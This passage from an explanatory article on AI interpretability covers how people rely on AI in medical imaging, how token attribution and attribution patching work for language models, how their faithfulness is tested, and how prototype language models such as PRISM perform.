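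Explanations do not always have this effect. Yan and colleagues found that when the network was wrong, most radiologists rejected its risk estimate but still saw a resemblance between the lesion and the prototypes. They suggest that prototypes can help a doctor keep to a correct first judgement, though their evidence for this is a questionnaire. In Nicolson and colleagues' trial, participants more often relied on the network too little than too much. With explanations, they ignored the network when it was closer to the truth than their own estimate more than twice as often as they followed it when it was further away. The network's average error was only 9.4 days, so participants would have done better on average by copying it every time.

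Measuring over-reliance requires knowing when the AI was wrong, and medical labels can themselves be wrong. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), 51 participants judged medical images with an AI's predictions. Over-reliance was 15.6% by the original labels for 50 images, but 7.8% by an independent radiologist standard applied to the 27 unambiguous images. The new labels reclassified 101 answers from over-reliance to appropriate reliance and 51 the other way, which lowered the rate by 3.6 percentage points. Leaving out the other 23 images lowered it by another 4.2 points. The AI raised no false alarms on the 27 images, so every remaining case of over-reliance was a participant accepting its failure to detect disease.

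## Can language models be explained in the same two ways?

Post-hoc attribution methods for images can be applied to text with modest changes. Prototype networks are harder to adapt because they rely on a fixed list of classes. A large language model such as Meta's Llama reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, uses the scores to choose the next token, and repeats this until the answer is complete. Each step is therefore a classification with tens of thousands of classes.

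### From pixels to tokens

A word cannot change by a small amount as a pixel's brightness can, so the score has no gradient with respect to the word itself. The model first looks up each token's embedding, a learned vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and gradient methods take the gradient with respect to those numbers. Adding up the attributions of all the numbers in an embedding gives the token's attribution.

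The baseline is harder to define for text, because no word represents the absence of information as a black image does. Sundararajan and colleagues set the embeddings to zero. They argue that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so a zero vector represents a word with no importance. But no token has this embedding, so the model could never receive the baseline as text. Sarpong and Commey list a paraphrase as another possible baseline. A paraphrase is real text, but the attributions then explain only why the two wordings get different scores.

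Suppose a toy model rates how favourable the phrase "not good" is. The embedding of "not" is (1, 1) and that of "good" is (2, 0). If $P$ is the sum of the first numbers and $Q$ the sum of the second, the score is

$$F = P\,(2 - 3Q)$$

The phrase has $P = 3$ and $Q = 1$, so its score is −3, and the zero baseline scores 0. At a fraction $\alpha$ of the way from the baseline to the phrase, $P = 3\alpha$ and $Q = \alpha$. The gradient for a first number is $2 - 3Q$, which averages 0.5 over the path. The gradient for a second number is $-3P$, which averages −4.5.

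| Word | First number | Second number | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| not | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 | 1 × (−4.5) = −4.5 | −4 |
| good | 2 × 0.5 = 1 | 0 × (−4.5) = 0 | 1 |

The attributions add up to −3, as completeness requires. Integrated gradients give "good" a positive value because the word raises the score early in the path, where the negation is still weak. In the full phrase, however, "good" lowers the score. Setting its embedding to zero raises the score from −3 to −1, so occlusion would give the word an attribution of −2.

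On real text, Sundararajan and colleagues explained a classifier that predicts what type of answer a question calls for. The attributions highlighted sensible phrases, such as "total number" for numerical answers. They also showed that the classifier wrongly treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question.

### One answer, hundreds of outputs

A bird classifier makes one prediction per photograph, but a language model writes its answer token by token, and each token's score needs its own explanation. If a prompt has 100 tokens and the answer has 200, a full explanation contains 20,000 attributions to the prompt and 19,900 to earlier tokens of the answer.

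One way to reduce this number is to explain only the token where an answer goes wrong. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attribute the difference between the wrong token's score and that of a correct alternative. This removes evidence that supports both tokens equally, much as Finer-CAM does for two similar species.

Another approach keeps the whole answer but links the attributions of successive tokens in a graph, which also counts the prompt's indirect influence through earlier parts of the answer. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) added such graphs to five existing methods and tested them on Llama 3 8B and Qwen 3 8B. In tests that deleted whole sentences from the prompt, the graphs improved the result in all 40 comparisons across two datasets and two measures.

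### Tests of token attribution

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) sets two conditions for a faithful attribution. It must predict how altering the input changes the model's output, and the altered inputs must be of a kind the model was trained on. Gradient methods fail the first condition because hiding a word is a much larger change than a gradient describes. Perturbation methods fail the second unless the training data included texts with hidden words.

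Tan and colleagues compared three methods on 60 errors that small language models made in instruction following, mathematics, programming and tool use. They masked the highest-ranked input tokens until the model no longer preferred the wrong token. CP-LRP is an older version of relevance propagation that treats attention weights as constants.

| Method | Tokens masked on average | Errors removed |
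|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 1.7 | 100% |
| CP-LRP | 2.0 | 100% |
| Plain gradient | 3.7 | 96.7% |

In one case, the prompt asked for a travel plan in Shakespearean style without commas, and the model wrote a comma. The gradient mainly highlighted "Japan" and "Shakespearean", while both relevance methods highlighted "not allowed" and "commas". However, the test counts an error as removed even if the model switches to another wrong token, and the comparison does not include a random ranking. The test also covers only errors that the researchers could trace to one token and correct by replacing it, which was possible for 17% to 41% of failures, depending on the benchmark.

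Reading the attributions also takes judgement. Two annotators judged whether the attributions explained a programming error. They agreed in only 47% of cases before discussing their criteria, and in 88% of cases in a later set.

Huang and Chan (2026) ran a larger comparison of eight methods, with random attributions as a baseline, in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*. They first found a flaw in an existing test, which keeps each token with a probability equal to its attribution, scaled from 0 to 1, and checks how well the output is preserved. On film reviews, random attributions scored higher than integrated gradients (0.132 versus 0.089) because they kept more words on average (80 versus 18).

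Huang and Chan correct this by raising all of a method's attributions to the same power, chosen so that every method keeps the same share of words. For example, attributions of 0.81 and 0.25 keep 53% of words on average, but their square roots, 0.9 and 0.5, keep 70%. The table averages the corrected scores over five datasets and two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Higher is better in both columns. The first measures how well the output is preserved when important words remain, and the second measures how much it changes when they are removed.

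| Method | Keeping important words | Removing important words |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Last-layer attention | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Plain gradient | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Gradient times input | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| ReAGent | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.47 | 0.72 |

Value Zeroing and ReAGent are perturbation methods. The first sets a token's internal representation to zero, and the second replaces tokens with plausible alternatives from another language model. Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's method, combines gradients with attention. Much of its lead in the last column comes from one dataset on one model. On average, all eight methods beat random attributions in the first column, and five clearly do in the second. But most beat them only when the test keeps or removes more than about half of the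 words. Either the methods rank the most important words badly, or a few words never give the model enough context.

Results also depend on the task. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) tested integrated gradients on Llama-3.1-8B by comparing performance with the top-ranked tokens restored and with them masked. The gap was 61.6 points for reading comprehension, 14.6 for factual recall and 11.1 for film reviews. A likely reason is that the answer to a comprehension question often depends on a few words, while a reviewer expresses an opinion many times. On hate speech, *DMDIntel* (2026) found that integrated gradients did well in a masking test by highlighting a few toxic keywords, but missed words that mattered because of their context.

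### Attribution patching

Post-hoc methods can also measure the effect of activations inside a model. Activation patching runs the model on two prompts, such as "The Colosseum is in the city of" and "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of". It copies one activation from the Eiffel Tower run into the Colosseum run and records how much the score of "Paris" rises relative to "Rome". Each activation requires its own forward pass, so testing every token's vector at every layer takes 1,512 passes for a 54-token prompt and a 28-layer model.

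Attribution patching estimates all these effects from a single gradient. Let $a$ be an activation in the Colosseum run, $a'$ the same activation in the Eiffel Tower run, and $L$ the score of "Paris" minus that of "Rome". Then

$$L(a') - L(a) \approx (a' - a) \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial a}$$

Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to evaluate the formula for every activation in the model. The estimate is exact if $L$ is linear between $a$ and $a'$, but can be badly wrong otherwise. Like the plain gradient, it misses effects where the output has saturated.

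This can happen in attention. If an attention head scores two tokens and one token's score is 5 higher before softmax, that token gets a weight of 0.993. A patch that makes its score 5 lower than the other's reduces the weight by 0.987, but the gradient predicts a drop of only 0.066.

Normalisation layers cause a different error. Their output does not depend on the input vector's length, so the gradient along the vector's own direction is zero. If a patch replaces the last token's final vector with zeros, the estimated effect is therefore zero, even though the patch erases everything the model has computed for its prediction.

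The estimate is therefore more reliable for small changes, such as those to one attention head among many, than for changes to a token's entire vector. Averaging the gradient over several points between $a$ and $a'$ reduces the error but takes more passes. A safeguard that takes less computation is to use the estimate to find promising activations and then patch those directly. Both kinds of patching also need a suitable pair of prompts, which Tan and colleagues note is often hard to construct for real failures.

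### Sentences and phrases as prototypes

Only two of the 53 papers in the survey by Elhadri and colleagues concern text. *Prototype Transformer* (Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues, 2026) describes several sizes of prototype that researchers have tried. ProtoAttend compares a text with entire training examples, and ProtoLens works with spans shorter than a sentence. ProtoryNet matches each sentence of a text to a prototype sentence and classifies the resulting sequence. It might represent a hotel review as a friendly welcome, then a dirty room, then a refusal to return.

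A prototype sentence is easier to show than an image patch because the user can read it. The reason for a match is still ambiguous, since two sentences may have similar vectors because of their topic, tone or wording. Elhadri and colleagues consider it unclear what should count as a prototype in text. They cite a proposal to adopt criteria from linguistics, under which a prototypical sentence is an affirmative statement in the active voice. Many informative sentences in reviews and emails would not meet these criteria. Two papers are also too few to estimate how much prototypes reduce accuracy in text classification, whereas the matched comparisons on birds provide such an estimate for photographs.

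### Prototypes for open-ended generation

When the classes are fixed, each prototype is evidence for a particular class, as a patch of a woodpecker's head is for one species. In open-ended text, many continuations can be right. After "it can be fixed with a little", the next word could be "help", "glue" or "patience", but a stored training example contains only one continuation.

A final layer like ProtoPNet's would also need 823 million weights for 16,384 prototypes and GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. That is more than half as many as a whole model of 1.6 billion parameters.

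Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Language Models*, avoid this cost with a design called PRISM. At each step, PRISM compares the model's final vector $z$ with all prototypes and selects the most similar ones, for example 32. It multiplies each selected prototype $p_i$ by its similarity $a_i$ and collects whatever the prototypes do not account for in a residual $r$. The existing output matrix $W$ converts each part into token scores:

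$$Wz = Wr + \sum_i a_i\, W p_i$$

In a children's story with the gap above, one prototype mainly supported "bit", as in "a little bit", and another supported "help" and "work". Two terms in the training loss pull prototypes and token vectors towards each other. PRISM has no projection step, so a prototype is the centre of a group of similar contexts rather than a stored example. A user can look up training passages near a prototype, but a different language model wrote the prototypes' names.

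The sum is exact, but it would be exact for any set of vectors, because the residual contains whatever they leave out. The model's output is still $Wz$, as in an ordinary language model. PRISM's claim to built-in interpretability therefore depends on how much of the prediction the prototypes account for. In a small model trained on children's stories, removing the prototypes raised the prediction loss from 1.25 to 9.33, while removing the residual raised it to 1.89. The prototypes account for most of the prediction, but the residual also matters.

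The next table compares PRISM with ordinary models trained on the same 10 billion tokens. Accuracy is the average over seven benchmarks. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts unseen text, so lower is better.

| Parameters and training text | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, PRISM | Perplexity, ordinary | Perplexity, PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million, FineWeb-Edu | 44.23 | 42.91 | 21.45 | 23.56 |
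| 350 million, FineWeb-Edu | 46.20 | 44.88 | 17.83 | 20.22 |
| 760 million, FineWeb-Edu | 47.35 | 45.22 | 16.18 | 18.38 |
| 1.6 billion, FineWeb-Edu | 48.89 | 48.95 | 15.24 | 15.96 |
| 1.6 billion, Nemotron-CC | 49.67 | 47.32 | 15.50 | 17.90 |

PRISM matched the ordinary model's accuracy in only one of the five comparisons, and its perplexity was always worse. The tie came from a later run with more prototypes and fewer of them active at once, so it does not show that the accuracy gap disappears with size. On Nemotron-CC, PRISM needed five times as much training text to reach the ordinary model's accuracy.

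Prototypes also give users some control. Ley and colleagues suppressed 86 prototypes associated with sexual content and compared 50,000 pairs of generated texts. The average rating for sexual content, on a scale from 0 to 2, fell from 0.668 to 0.154, and text quality barely changed. This shows that the prototypes affect the output. It is weaker evidence that people understand the prototypes, because the researchers chose ones that raise the scores of sexual words, so suppressing them lowers those scores directly.

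PRISM explains only the last step, and the transformer that computes $z$ remains opaque, like the backbone of an image prototype network. Yordanov and colleagues place prototypes deeper in the model, replacing attention in every layer with 32 channels, each controlled by a learned vector. Some vectors came to represent concepts that people can name, such as "woman", but the vectors are not tied to particular training examples. In the largest test, the model's perplexity was 29.5, compared with 25.8 for a similar model with ordinary attention.
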